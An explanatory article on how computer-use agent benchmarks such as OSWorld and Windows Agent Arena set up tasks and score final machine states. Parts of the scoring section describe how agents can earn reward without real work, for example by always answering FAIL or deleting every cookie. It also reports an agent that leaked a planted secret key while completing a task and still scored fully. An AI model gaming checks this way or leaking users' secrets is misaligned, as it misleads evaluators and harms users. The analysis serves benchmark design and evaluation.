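# Execution-based benchmarks for computer-use agents: how OSWorld and Windows Agent Arena score, what the scores mean, and why they are hard to train on

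## Computer-use agents and the benchmarks that run them

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and sometimes through code. The user types an instruction in ordinary language, such as "email my colleague some possible meeting dates", and the agent opens the mail program, writes the message and sends it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) classifies 87 such agents. Older agents mostly learned by trial and error, while newer ones build on large language models, many of which can read images as well as text.

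Researchers compare computer-use agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, April 2024) has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. *Windows AgentArena* (Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues, September 2024) has 154 tasks on Windows. Both put the agent in a live environment, a running computer that responds to what the agent does. The computer is a virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software), so the agent's mistakes do no damage outside it and the operator can reset it for the next task. When the agent stops, a script called the checker inspects the files, settings and application data left on the machine and returns a score. This is called execution-based evaluation because the score depends on the result of the agent's actions, not on which actions it took.

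### The agent's loop

At the start of a task, the agent receives the instruction and an observation of the machine, which can be a screenshot, an accessibility tree, or both. An accessibility tree is the operating system's text description of what is on the screen, which screen readers for blind users also rely on. Web browsers produce one too, and *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as listing each element's role (such as link or button), text and properties. The raw tree for a full desktop can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, so Xie and colleagues reduce it to each element's tag, name, text, position and size.

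The agent responds to each observation with an action. In OSWorld, this is a short piece of Python code, such as `click(300, 540)` to click at a given pixel or `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')` to copy. The virtual machine runs the code, the screen changes, and the agent receives a new observation. Each such cycle is called a step. Steps repeat until the agent outputs DONE, outputs FAIL because it judges the task impossible, or reaches the step limit, which Xie and colleagues set at 15 in their original experiments. The full attempt is called an episode, and the recorded sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory.

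A language model tends to plan in phrases like "click the submit button", which the agent must then convert into screen coordinates. This conversion is called grounding. An agent with the right plan can still fail because it clicks thirty pixels too far to the left.

Xie and colleagues state the loop formally as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard mathematical model of an agent acting in a world that it sees only in part. Bonatti and colleagues use the same definition. It has five components, written (S, O, A, T, R):

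- S, the state space, contains every condition the machine could be in, including files, settings and all running programs.
- O, the observation space, contains everything the agent could receive as input: instructions, screenshots, accessibility trees.
- A, the action space, contains every mouse and keyboard action open to the agent, along with the signals for waiting and stopping.
- T: S × A → S, the transition function, takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. Here the operating system and its applications do that work.
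- R: S × A → [0, 1], the reward function, returns a number between 0 and 1, which the checker supplies at the end of the episode.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Xie and colleagues define T as a deterministic function. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define it as returning probabilities over possible next states, which suits a computer where a web page may load late or a pop-up may appear.

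Partial observability matters more in practice. As Sager and colleagues point out, a screenshot may show only the foreground application, while the state includes every process on the machine. An agent that saved a file ten steps ago may see no trace of this on the current screen, so it needs a record of earlier steps. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore models the agent as a policy π(aₜ | ℓ, hₜ, oₜ), the probability of choosing action aₜ at step t given the instruction ℓ, the history hₜ of earlier observations and actions, and the current observation oₜ. The agent's objective is to maximize the expected sum of rewards over the episode. If the reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, this expected sum is the probability of completing the task.

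### Scoring against a recording

An agent can be tested without any of this machinery. Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind2Web*, had people carry out 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, averaging 7.3 actions per task, and saved the pages and actions. The agent sees the task, one saved page, and the actions the human had taken up to that point. It then predicts which element of the page to use next and whether to click it, type into it or select an option. The step counts as correct if both the element and the operation match the recording. The test then moves on to the next saved page, whatever the agent predicted.

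This is a static benchmark. It takes few resources to run, gives the same result every time, and shows which step went wrong. A task counts as passed only if every step matches, which is a strict standard. On the easiest of their three test sets, Deng and colleagues' best model got 52.0% of steps right and passed 5.2% of tasks.

Step-matching is still used. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (October 2026) applies it to two collections of Android phone recordings. A click counts as correct if it lands inside the box around the target element, typed text if it matches the recorded text, and a scroll if it goes in the recorded direction. A looser measure of grounding accepts any click whose distance from the recorded point is within 14% of the screen's width.

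Xie and colleagues gave two reasons for building a live environment instead. One is that a recording shows only one way of doing the task, so matching against it penalises other correct solutions. Even an extra click can count as an error. The web agent in *ScribeAgent* (2024) clicks on a text box before typing into it, as most people would, but Mind2Web's recordings omit the click. Deng and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that an agent may fail on a saved website merely because it took a path that nobody recorded.

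In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) scored the same agents twice on 90 Mind2Web tasks, once against the recordings and once on the live websites, where a human watched and judged whether the agent had completed the task. Their own agent, SeeAct, uses GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that reads images. Another agent used FLAN-T5-XL, a much smaller language model trained on Mind2Web's recordings.

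| Agent | Every step matches the recording | At most one mismatch | Task completed on the live site |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, with a person locating the element it described | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

SeeAct matched the recording on 3 of 90 tasks but completed 34 on the live sites. The ranking also changes, with FLAN-T5-XL scoring twice as high as SeeAct when one mismatch is allowed but less than a quarter as high on the live sites. FLAN-T5-XL's training probably explains part of this, since a model can learn the habits of Mind2Web's annotators without learning much about completing tasks. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the sample is small and Zheng and colleagues had to replace some tasks after the websites changed, but the gap between 3 and 34 is too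 large for these problems to explain.

Recordings penalise alternatives to the recorded actions, but this only partly explains why agents score lower against them than in live environments. A live environment also lets an agent notice a mistake and go back. *UItron* (2025), which tested agents on Chinese phone apps, found that the same model consistently scored higher live than against recordings, and attributes the difference to the agent's ability to explore and recover.

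Yang and colleagues identify two weaknesses in step-matching. First, several actions are usually valid at a given screen, but the recording contains only one of them. A match therefore shows that the agent's action was valid, but a mismatch doesn't show whether it was valid or invalid. They call such a signal partially verifiable. Second, a live agent drifts. A small early error takes it to screens that no annotator visited, and a score collected on the annotator's screens is little evidence of how the agent will behave there.

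Static benchmarks can be improved. For *OpenCUA* (2025), annotators built a set of 100 tasks and listed several acceptable actions at each step. Step scores on this set rise with live success, at least when the live episodes stop at 15 steps. Enough annotation can therefore partly answer the first objection from Xie and colleagues, because it lets a recording credit more than one solution.

Their other objection, which is harder to fix, is that recordings rule out learning by interaction. An agent cannot try a menu, find that it was the wrong one and try another, because the saved pages exist only for the path the annotator took. To improve through its own attempts, an agent needs a machine that responds to them.

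### From toy web pages to whole desktops

Live environments for this purpose go back to 2017, when Tianlin Shi and colleagues published MiniWoB, a collection of web pages measuring 160 by 210 pixels. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) extended it into MiniWoB++, with longer tasks, shifting layouts and more varied wording. In a typical task, the agent must tick certain checkboxes and press "Submit".

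In July 2023, WebArena replaced the toy pages with working websites: a shop, a discussion forum, a site for collaborative software development and a system for managing an online store. Researchers host the sites on their own machines, which keeps the content from changing between tests. Zhou and colleagues wrote 812 tasks for these sites and scored agents on functional correctness, meaning whether the agent achieved the goal. For some tasks, this involves checking the website's database, for example to see whether an order exists.

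OSWorld expanded testing from the browser to the whole desktop. Its tasks can begin in a spreadsheet and end in an email, and the agent has full use of the mouse and keyboard. Scoring such varied tasks is laborious because no single rule can check both a cropped photograph and a deleted cookie. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different evaluation functions, against 5 in WebArena by their count. Bonatti and colleagues then adapted the framework to Windows to make Windows Agent Arena. They adapted about two thirds of their tasks from OSWorld and wrote the rest for Windows. Because the two benchmarks overlap this much, good results on both are weaker evidence than good results on two independently designed tests.

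OSWorld scores have risen from 12.24% for the best model in the original paper to the 83.4% that *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Dong argues that such a score does not explain the remaining failures. An agent that mistypes needs a different fix from one that misclicks, but a checker that looks only at the final result may give both a zero. This lack of detail is a bigger problem for training on the scores than for interpreting them.

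### Two ways to train an agent

Imitation learning, also called supervised fine-tuning or behaviour cloning, trains a model on demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of a person or another agent doing a task. At each step the model receives what the demonstrator saw, and training raises the probability it gives to the action the demonstrator took. This requires only the stored data, not a live environment. However, demonstrations cover only a small share of the situations a computer can present, as Liu and colleagues observed, and a model trained only on them may not handle the rest.

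In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. The live environment supplies the data, and the checker's score can serve as the reward. Li and colleagues describe a recent shift towards this approach in work on language-model agents, where developers had mostly trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's trajectories.

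The checker's score is hard to train on because it carries little information. It is a sparse reward, meaning a training signal that arrives rarely, in this case once per episode and often as a zero. Liu and colleagues noted in 2018 that in web tasks the reward comes only at the end and only a small fraction of possible action sequences earn it. An agent that can click anywhere and type anything may go through a great many episodes without one success, leaving it nothing to reinforce. Even when some episodes succeed, a zero at the end of a 15-step episode does not identify the step that caused the failure.

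Dense supervision, by contrast, gives a training signal for every step or nearly every step. A 15-step demonstration provides 15 examples of correct actions. In *CUA-Suite*, Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected about 10,000 demonstrations in 87 desktop applications, with about 55 hours of screen video and a log of every click and keystroke. They use "dense" more broadly, to include labels for the elements on the screen.

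Nayak and colleagues argue that OSWorld, Windows Agent Arena and similar benchmarks are excellent for scoring agents, but often lack the dense, offline supervision a model needs to learn the job from scratch, leaving it with sparse rewards. Xie and colleagues had presented OSWorld as a place for agents to learn as well as a test. These positions are compatible, since an environment can permit learning but make it very slow, and few developers start from scratch. Anyone already running such a benchmark still has to decide whether to use it for training too.

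## Building the environment and setting up a task

A live environment has to start every agent on the same computer, in the same state, with the same files open. OSWorld and Windows Agent Arena both do this with a virtual machine, a saved copy of its state, and a short configuration file for each task.

### The machine and its snapshot

A container, the lighter alternative to a virtual machine, packages a program with everything it needs but shares the core of its host computer's operating system. Xie and colleagues chose virtual machines because each one runs its own operating system, so a Linux server can run a complete Windows desktop. Virtual machines also offer snapshots, which store the complete state of a computer at one moment so that the operator can return the machine to it at any time.

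OSWorld's main benchmark runs on Ubuntu, largely for copyright reasons. Apple restricts macOS to its own hardware, Windows needs a licence, and ChromeOS depends on a Google account. OSWorld reports that Linux ran on only 3.1% of desktop computers in 2023, against 69.5% for Windows, but choosing Ubuntu allowed the team to publish the finished virtual machine for anyone to download. Windows Agent Arena uses Windows 11, which its team could not distribute in the same way, so users download a trial copy from Microsoft and run scripts that prepare it. Two laboratories that do this a year apart may end up with slightly different machines.

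### From the configuration file to the first screen

Each task has a configuration file in JSON, a plain-text format made of named fields. The file contains the instruction for the agent, the steps that prepare the machine, and the details the checker needs at the end. In OSWorld, preparation has three stages:

1. The host starts the virtual machine and returns it to the snapshot.
2. If the task needs files, the host downloads them and copies them into the virtual machine over a local network connection.
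3. If the task needs anything further, the host runs commands inside the machine, for example to open browser tabs, resize a window or turn a presentation to page five.

The second and third stages are there because people usually ask for help partway through their work, such as when a spreadsheet is half finished or a program has just crashed, rather than at an empty desktop. Xie and colleagues wanted tasks to begin in situations like these, and their 369 tasks have 302 different starting states.

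OSWorld creates each task's starting state by running preparation steps listed in a configuration file, rather than by restoring a snapshot saved for that task. Xie and colleagues decided against separate snapshots because each would also record a great deal of hardware state unrelated to the task, which would bring it to gigabytes. Snapshots for all 302 starting states would take up at least hundreds of gigabytes. A configuration file is a few dozen lines of text, and a maintainer can correct it in an editor. The task files still have a field for naming a snapshot, but OSWorld's user guide now marks it as deprecated in favour of the preparation steps.

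Preparation steps are less reliable than a restored snapshot, which is identical every time. The steps run again before every episode and can fail each time, for example if a download stalls or a program opens too slowly for the next command. Writing them also took about an hour per task.

Windows Agent Arena uses the same kind of configuration file. In one task, the instruction is "Make the line spacing of first two paragraphs into double line spacing". In Bonatti and colleagues' design, a client program reads the file and sends the preparation steps to a small web server running inside the Windows machine. The server fetches the document and opens it in LibreOffice Writer, a free word processor. It then sends back an observation, which the client passes to the agent along with the instruction. The observation gives the agent a picture of the screen with the document on it, the titles of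 the open windows and the contents of the clipboard.

The agent then has to select two paragraphs, find the spacing setting and apply it. It probably also has to save the file, because the checker will compare the saved document with a correct copy. In Bonatti and colleagues' human baseline, one person needed an average of 8.3 steps per Writer task.

Preparation can involve mouse clicks. In another task, the agent must make the video player VLC save its recordings to the desktop. The configuration file's two preparation steps launch VLC and run a line of Python that clicks at (960, 540). That point is the exact centre of OSWorld's default screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels. Windows Agent Arena uses a screen of 1440 by 900, where the same point lies well to the right of centre and below it. The click may still land harmlessly on the VLC window, but it looks like a leftover from the Linux version,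 and a script with fixed coordinates can easily break when the screen size changes.

The tasks adapted from OSWorld kept their file structure, but much of the content had to change. Bonatti and colleagues replaced Linux file paths with Windows ones, rewrote terminal commands for PowerShell (the Windows command line), and set up a relay so that programs outside the virtual machine could communicate with the browsers inside it. They also corrected some starting conditions and checkers, and reworded instructions. For example, in one OSWorld task, the agent turns a web page into a PDF. The Windows version adds that the agent should choose "Save as PDF" and not "Microsoft Print to PDF", another way to make a PDF that is available on Windows but not on Ubuntu.

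### Choosing what the agent observes

An experimenter can give the agent the screen in several forms, and the choice affects the score. Xie and colleagues tested four.

A plain screenshot is closest to what a person sees, and it works with any program because it needs no special support from the software. But the agent must find the pixel coordinates of every target itself. The accessibility tree supplies those coordinates as text, so even a model that cannot read images can use it. However, the tree is long, and its quality depends on whether each application's developers labelled their buttons and menus properly. On Windows it is also slow to fetch. Bonatti and colleagues found that this took from a few seconds to several minutes, depending on how complex the screen was.

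The third option is to supply both. The fourth, known as Set-of-Marks, draws a numbered box around each element in the screenshot. The agent answers with a number, and software converts it into coordinates. This removes most of the difficulty of grounding, provided the boxes are accurate and the target has one.

The table gives the success rates that Xie and colleagues measured on OSWorld for four models that read images.

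| Model | Screenshot | Accessibility tree | Both | Set-of-Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 5.26% | not tested | 12.17% | 11.77% |
| GPT-4o | 5.03% | 11.36% | 11.21% | 4.59% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 5.40% | 4.81% | 5.10% | 7.79% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.42% | not tested | 4.41% | 6.72% |

No option is best for every model. GPT-4o scored more than twice as high with the tree as with a screenshot alone, and combining the two did not raise its score further. Gemini Pro 1.5 did about equally well with the tree, the screenshot, or both, with results that differ by only about two tasks out of 369. Set-of-Marks helped Gemini and Claude but hurt GPT-4o badly. Xie and colleagues suspect that the boxes clutter crowded screens, such as a spreadsheet where every cell gets one. They also note that some tasks require clicking a point that no box marks.

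These models are from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. They do show that a success rate depends on both the model and the input it receives, so two published scores are comparable only if the agents received the same kind of observation. Xie and colleagues expected screenshots alone to work best in the long run, despite the low scores, because that is the only option that doesn't rely on extra information from the software.

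Along with the current screen, Windows Agent Arena's agent, Navi, receives the previous screenshot, which helps it judge whether its last action worked, and a block of text where it can keep notes between steps. Navi always uses Set-of-Marks, but the boxes can come from different sources. Its success rate was 12.5% with boxes drawn only by OmniParser, a model that detects icons and text in an image, and 19.5% when Bonatti and colleagues added boxes from the accessibility tree, the best result in their paper.

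### Choosing what the agent can do

The Python code for OSWorld's actions uses pyautogui, a library that controls the mouse and keyboard. Xie and colleagues preferred it to similar tools because it worked better across operating systems. It also covers everything a person can do with a mouse and keyboard. Earlier web benchmarks offered a fixed set of actions that left some out, such as right-clicking or holding down Ctrl to select several items. Even an agent with a capable model cannot do a task that depends on a missing action.

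Because actions are code, an agent can also combine several operations in one action. A loop that presses the down arrow twenty times counts as a single step, which matters under a limit of 15 steps. The code must be valid Python, and models sometimes write unexpected calls. When they could not locate an element, some wrote `locateOnScreen('Apple.png')`, which searches the screen for a stored picture.

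Besides DONE and FAIL, Xie and colleagues give the agent a third signal, WAIT, which lets time pass, for example while a page loads. FAIL is the right answer to 30 of the 369 tasks, about 8%. These tasks ask for features the software has dropped or never had, and many come from real users who believed the feature existed. Without such tasks, an agent that never gives up would lose no points for it.

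OSWorld also has a more restricted set of actions for reinforcement learning. It consists of 13 action types, such as CLICK and SCROLL, each with a fixed set of parameters, plus the same three signals. Xie and colleagues reasoned that a model learns more effectively from a small, definite set of actions than from all of Python. In their own experiments, they mostly used pyautogui code because it takes less text to describe to the model.

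Windows Agent Arena also accepts pyautogui code, but adds ready-made functions. An agent can call `open_program` to start an application by name or `move_id` to move the mouse to a numbered element. Bonatti and colleagues found such functions relatively precise. `open_program` also makes part of the test easier, because the agent doesn't have to find the application in the Start menu.

### Resetting the machine and running many at once

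After the checker returns its score, the host restores the snapshot and prepares the next task. Restoring the snapshot undoes the agent's changes to the machine, including deleted files and altered settings, but not changes outside it, such as an email already sent or a file in an online account.

Running all 154 tasks one after another would take about 4 to 26 hours. Bonatti and colleagues estimate that a typical task takes 10 to 20 steps and that each step takes 10 to 30 seconds, including the call to the language model.

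Researchers who train robots in simulation can avoid much of this wait. A physics simulator calculates where everything will be a fraction of a second later, then repeats the calculation. Nothing happens between calculations, so a fast computer can simulate an hour of walking in minutes. An operating system has no single calculation to speed up. As Bonatti and colleagues point out, it runs many processes asynchronously, meaning that each goes at its own pace. One program waits for the disk, another for a reply from a website, and a third for the first to finish. Running the clock ten times faster would make programs time out too early, because the website would not reply any sooner.

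The remaining option is to run many machines at the same time. OSWorld's original design starts several virtual machines on one host. Bonatti and colleagues object that an ordinary computer has enough memory and processing power for only a handful, and for fewer if the agent also runs its own models there.

Windows Agent Arena puts the client, the agent, the checkers and a complete Windows 11 virtual machine in one Docker container. The same container runs on a researcher's own computer or on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. On Azure, each rented machine gets its own container and a share of the tasks, and the system combines the results at the end. Researchers can use up to one machine per task.

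Bonatti and colleagues advertise a full run in as little as 20 minutes, and most of their configurations finished faster, the quickest in 6.5 minutes. But the best-scoring configuration took 45 minutes because OmniParser ran on CPUs instead of GPUs. Running tasks in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing time, which becomes a serious expense when the same environments are used for training.

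OSWorld has since closed most of this gap. In July 2025, Xie and colleagues released an updated version, OSWorld-Verified, that can run on Amazon's cloud service and finish within an hour.

### Live websites and self-hosted copies

A snapshot controls what is on the machine, but many tasks involve websites that someone else runs. In OSWorld's PDF task, the preparation steps open a post on the blog of Lilian Weng, an AI researcher. At the end of the episode, the checker makes its own PDF from the same address, so the reference changes if Weng edits the post. But the configuration file also specifies the name of the PDF that the agent should leave on the desktop, and Chrome takes its default file name from the page's title. If Weng changed the title, an agent that did everything correctly would save the PDF under a different name, and the checker would not find it.

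OSWorld's user guide defines labels for this risk. Each task file can rate the likelihood that its environment will change as low (a local presentation), medium (an established blog) or high (a site that often changes its layout). Other labels record whether the task needs a fixed address or a proxy, which routes traffic through another address in case the site has blocked the machine's own. These labels warn users of the benchmark but do not prevent the page from changing.

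The alternative is to run copies of websites on machines that the researchers control, as WebArena did with its shop, forum and other sites. The XLANG Lab and its collaborators built 31 websites for *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a successor to OSWorld with 108 much longer tasks. The sites include an email service, a bank, a team chat and portals for insurance claims and visa applications. They avoided the live equivalents because layouts drift, sites block automated visitors, and nobody can reproduce the history of a real account.

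The third reason matters especially for long tasks. Someone filing an expense claim relies on old emails, bank records and earlier claims that must all agree. Each task in *OSWORLD 2.0* begins with a consistent set of such records for an invented user. An experimenter could not set a real bank account to a chosen state before every episode or reset it afterwards.

The self-hosted sites in *OSWORLD 2.0* can deliver a new email or chat message while the agent is working, and the message may change what the agent should do. Because the researchers control when this happens, they can put every agent through the same interruption.

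A self-hosted copy of a website is less realistic than the live site. It has only the pages and functions its builders included, and it lacks the cookie banners, security checks and sudden redesigns that real users encounter. An agent may do well on 31 copied sites and then get stuck at the login page of a real one. Still, reproducibility matters more than realism for most uses of a benchmark. If two agents visit a live site in different months, a difference between their scores could come from the agents or from the site, and no one can go back to check which. Self-hosted sites are also safer for training, where an agent may repeat the same mistake thousands of times. Live sites are better for a final test before people rely on the agent.

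### How preparation fails

A rented Azure machine is itself a virtual machine, so running Windows Agent Arena there means running Windows as one virtual machine inside another. Only some Azure machine types support this, and Bonatti and colleagues list suitable ones. Choosing the wrong type is an easy mistake to notice, because the machine fails before any task begins.

Failures that affect only a few tasks are easier to miss. Eight OSWorld tasks use Google Drive, which the agent can start only if the machine can log in to a Google account. Xie and colleagues warn that the login may fail even when the operator has followed the instructions, because the machine's internet address has changed, Google is limiting requests, or the service is not available in that region. They let researchers either fix the eight tasks by hand or run only the other 361, and ask them to state which they did. The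 eight tasks are 2.2% of the benchmark, enough to reverse the order of two agents with similar scores.

A proxy can get around a site that blocks the machine, but according to OSWorld's user guide, the internet connection will fail if the proxy account runs out of money. The proxy settings and some of the tasks also require the virtual machine's password. Xie and colleagues changed the default password on cloud machines to keep intruders out. An operator who changes it again must give the new one to both the environment and the agent.

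In most of these cases the episode still runs. The agent sees a login page or an error message instead of a document, and it receives the same zero it would get for a wrong answer. Operators can find many of these failures by saving the first screenshot of every episode and looking through them.

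## Computing a score from the final state of the machine

When an episode ends, the host runs a short series of scripts that reduce the state of the virtual machine to a number between 0 and 1. In the design of Xie and colleagues, scoring has four stages:

1. Post-processing. The host gets the machine ready for inspection, for example by bringing a window to the front, saving an open file or restarting an application. Some programs write their settings to disk only when they close, so the checker might otherwise read an outdated file.
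2. Fetching evidence. Functions called getters copy whatever the check needs, such as a document, a settings file, the browser's cookies or the accessibility tree of the current screen.
3. Comparison. An evaluator function tests this evidence against a target, which may be a fixed rule, a correct copy of a file or a value from the web.
4. Result. The evaluator function returns the task's score.

The VLC task from the previous section, in which the agent must make the player save its recordings to the desktop, is a simple case. According to the configuration file that Bonatti and colleagues print, the getter fetches `vlcrc`, the file where VLC keeps its settings. The target is a rule containing the path of the desktop folder. The evaluator function finds the recording folder in `vlcrc` and compares it with that path. An agent would get the same score whether it clicked through VLC's menus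 or edited `vlcrc` in Notepad.

### The reward function

The reward function R pays out only at the last step of the episode. If T is that step, the rule is:

- At every step before T, the reward is 0.
- At step T of a feasible task, the reward is the checker's score for the final state, unless the agent's last action was FAIL, which earns 0.
- At step T of an infeasible task, the reward is 1 if the last action was FAIL and 0 otherwise.

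An agent that finishes the task but reaches the step limit before it outputs DONE can still pass, because the checker scores the final state of the machine.

R depends on the action as well as the state because some tasks are infeasible. In one Windows Agent Arena task, the user asks for a video's brightness to adjust automatically to the lighting in the room, which VLC cannot measure. No final state would count as success, so the agent earns its point by saying that the task is impossible.

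Because the correct response to an infeasible task is FAIL, an agent can score without doing any work. Since 30 of OSWorld's 369 tasks are infeasible, a program that immediately outputs FAIL on every task would score 8.1%. In the original experiments, the best model working from screenshots alone scored 5.8%. The program would score higher in some applications, such as the image editor GIMP, where 10 of the 26 tasks are infeasible and it would score 38%. An agent that never outputs FAIL cannot score above 91.9% on the full benchmark.

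Most scores are 0 or 1, but some checkers return decimals. Bonatti and colleagues distinguish binary rewards, for tasks with a strict rule such as whether a setting is on, from continuous rewards, for tasks where the result can be close to the target without matching it. One of their tasks is to set the current frame of a video as the desktop background. The checker scores how similar the agent's image is to a reference image.

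*OSWORLD 2.0* describes the original benchmark's scoring as pass or fail, which is nearly right, but a task can also earn partial credit. Xie and colleagues report that Mixtral scored 0.09% on the 101 tasks that involve several applications. Passing one task would have given it 0.99%, so it must have earned about a tenth of the credit for one task.

### How individual checkers work

In the line-spacing task, the checker compares the agent's document with a correct copy, which Bonatti and colleagues call the "gold" file. A minimal checker of this kind would work as follows:

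```
run the post-processing steps      # for example, save the open document
result = copy the agent's document from the virtual machine
gold   = download the correct copy

if the text of result differs from the text of gold:
    return 0
for each paragraph in result and its counterpart in gold:
    if their line spacing differs:
        return 0
return 1
```

Each line rules out an incorrect result. Without the text comparison, an agent could pass after accidentally deleting a sentence. The loop covers the whole document because an agent that double-spaced everything would satisfy a check on the first two paragraphs alone. An agent that formatted both paragraphs but didn't press Ctrl+S will pass if post-processing saves the document. Otherwise it gets a zero, because the file on disk still has the old spacing.

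Other tasks need different evidence. In one, the user wants to remove the tracking data that Amazon has stored in Chrome. The getter retrieves the browser's cookies, and the evaluator function checks whether any of Amazon's remain. An agent that deleted every cookie could also pass, even though it would have signed the user out of other sites.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they found no efficient way to detect side effects like this. *OSWORLD 2.0* adds eight safety checks but reports their results separately from the score. In one task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished a machine-learning project and uploaded the code to a shared repository, along with a secret access key that the researchers had planted in the files. The safety check caught the leak, but the agent still received a full score of 1.0.

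For a spreadsheet task, the getters fetch the agent's file from the virtual machine and a correct copy from cloud storage. The evaluator function can then compare the tables, or check only the property the user asked for, such as whether the top row stays in place when the user scrolls. A full comparison catches unwanted changes elsewhere in the file, but may reject a file over a harmless difference in layout.

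A stored answer doesn't work if the correct value keeps changing. When a task involves a researcher's citation count, for instance, the getter runs a small script that looks up the count on the web during evaluation. This keeps the benchmark up to date, but the check depends on a website that could block the script. The count could also rise after the agent reads it and before the script does.

Some evidence is never saved to a file. If the task is to write an email without sending it, the checker reads the draft from the accessibility tree of Thunderbird, the mail program. Other evidence is hard to access, so Xie and colleagues wrote an extension for the code editor VS Code that reports its internal settings, and used a decryption tool to read Thunderbird's account data.

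Writing and examining the check for an OSWorld task took about two hours on average, twice as long as writing the task's setup steps. Anyone adding a new application to the benchmark can therefore expect to spend more time on scoring than on setup.

### Checks on websites

Xie and colleagues count far fewer evaluation functions in web benchmarks than the 134 in OSWorld. Many of the web tasks come from templates, and tasks from the same template differ only in details such as a name or a date.

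| Benchmark | Tasks | Templates | Evaluation functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 | 241 | 5 |
| WorkArena | about 23,000 | 29 | 7 |
| OSWorld | 369 | none | 134 |

WebArena uses three kinds of checks. When the task is a question, a string check examines the agent's written answer. It may require an exact match, require certain phrases, or use a language model to judge whether the answer means the same as the reference. When the task is to find a page, a URL check compares the address where the agent stopped with the correct one. When the task is to change something, such as publishing a post, a short program retrieves the relevant content from the site and looks for the required values.

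A string check is the easiest of these to write, but it gives the least information about what the agent did, because the agent may have guessed the answer or known it from training. Checking a shop's database for a new order gives more information, because an order is much harder to create by luck.

WorkArena runs on ServiceNow, a commercial platform that companies use for internal requests such as ordering a laptop. If the task is to create a record, the checker queries the platform's database and compares the record's fields with the requested values. This resembles the spreadsheet comparison in OSWorld, except that one database holds all the records in a known format. On a desktop, every application stores its data in its own way, so a benchmark needs a separate method to read the data from each one.

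### Partial scores and binary completion in OSWorld 2.0

Pass-or-fail scoring is reasonable for a task that takes a person two minutes, but the median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes about 1.6 hours. A zero on a task that long could mean that the agent achieved nothing, or that it did nearly everything and made one mistake at the end.

Each task therefore has a rubric made up of checkpoints, 27.25 of them on average, each worth a certain share of the score. The benchmark's two measures follow from this rubric. If wᵢ is the weight of checkpoint i and cᵢ is the credit the agent earned on it, from 0 to 1, they amount to:

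- partial score = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ
- binary completion = 1 if the partial score is exactly 1.00, and 0 otherwise

All the checkpoints describe the final state, so the agent can satisfy them in any order. The partial score is still a single number computed at the end of the episode and does not reward intermediate goals.

Three of the benchmark's worked examples show what the two measures record:

| Task | Partial score | Binary completion | Where the agent lost points |
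|---|---|---|---|
| File an expense claim for a conference trip | 0.76 | 0 | Details of the daily allowance; images missing from the attachments |
| Rebuild a bracket in 3D from an engineering drawing | 0.35 | 0 | Diameter of the main cylinder; shape of the slots |
| Black out every spider in a video of a game | 0.69 | 0 | One mask on the wrong side of the frame; others covering too much background |

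Completing a task in full is hard when it has so many checkpoints. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of satisfying each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints, independently of the others. Its average partial score would be 95%, but it would complete only 25% of tasks (0.95²⁷). Real checkpoints are not independent, since an agent that misreads one rule can fail several at once, but the calculation helps explain how the best agent in the paper could have an average partial score of 54.8% and complete only 20.6% of tasks.

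The weights in a partial score are the benchmark designers' judgment of how much each part of the task matters. A score of 0.76 doesn't mean that the user has 76% of a usable expense claim, since an accounts department may reject a claim over one wrong figure. Binary completion is closer to what a user cares about, but partial scores are better for telling weak agents apart when nearly all of them complete no tasks.

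A language model judges the checkpoints that code cannot easily check, such as whether an email suits its recipient, by answering yes-or-no questions from a checklist. These checkpoints contribute 11.53% of the total score, and never more than half of any task's score. The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is also one of the agents on the benchmark and so judges some of its own work. In a test on 20 tasks, it agreed with human annotators on 98.5% of the judged checkpoints. An occasional wrong judgment barely changes an average partial score, but it can cause a completed task to be scored as failed.

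### From task scores to a success rate

The success rate is the sum of the task scores divided by the number of tasks. Every task has the same weight, so in OSWorld switching on one browser setting counts as much as completing a workflow across three applications. The success rate also depends on how long the agents could work, how many times they ran and which tasks the researchers counted.

A step limit affects some agents much more than others. *OSWORLD 2.0* gave every agent up to 500 steps and examined what went wrong. Limits on steps or time substantially held back the open-weight model MiniMax M3 on 34 of 108 tasks, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on only one. GPT-5.5 scored about 14% whether its limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. A higher limit might help MiniMax M3 but would probably do little for GPT-5.5.

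Combining several actions in one step also lets an agent do more within the step limit. With a tool that sends several actions at once, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 actions in 103 steps and had a completion rate of 20.6%. Without the tool, it averaged 191 actions in 191 steps and had a completion rate of 18.5%.

An agent's score varies between runs because language models' outputs are usually partly random. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on its low reasoning setting, five times on the same 50 OSWorld tasks. The average score was 90.8%, with a spread of 1.8 points between runs. Researchers who run an agent several times should report the average, since the best run will usually overstate what the agent can do.

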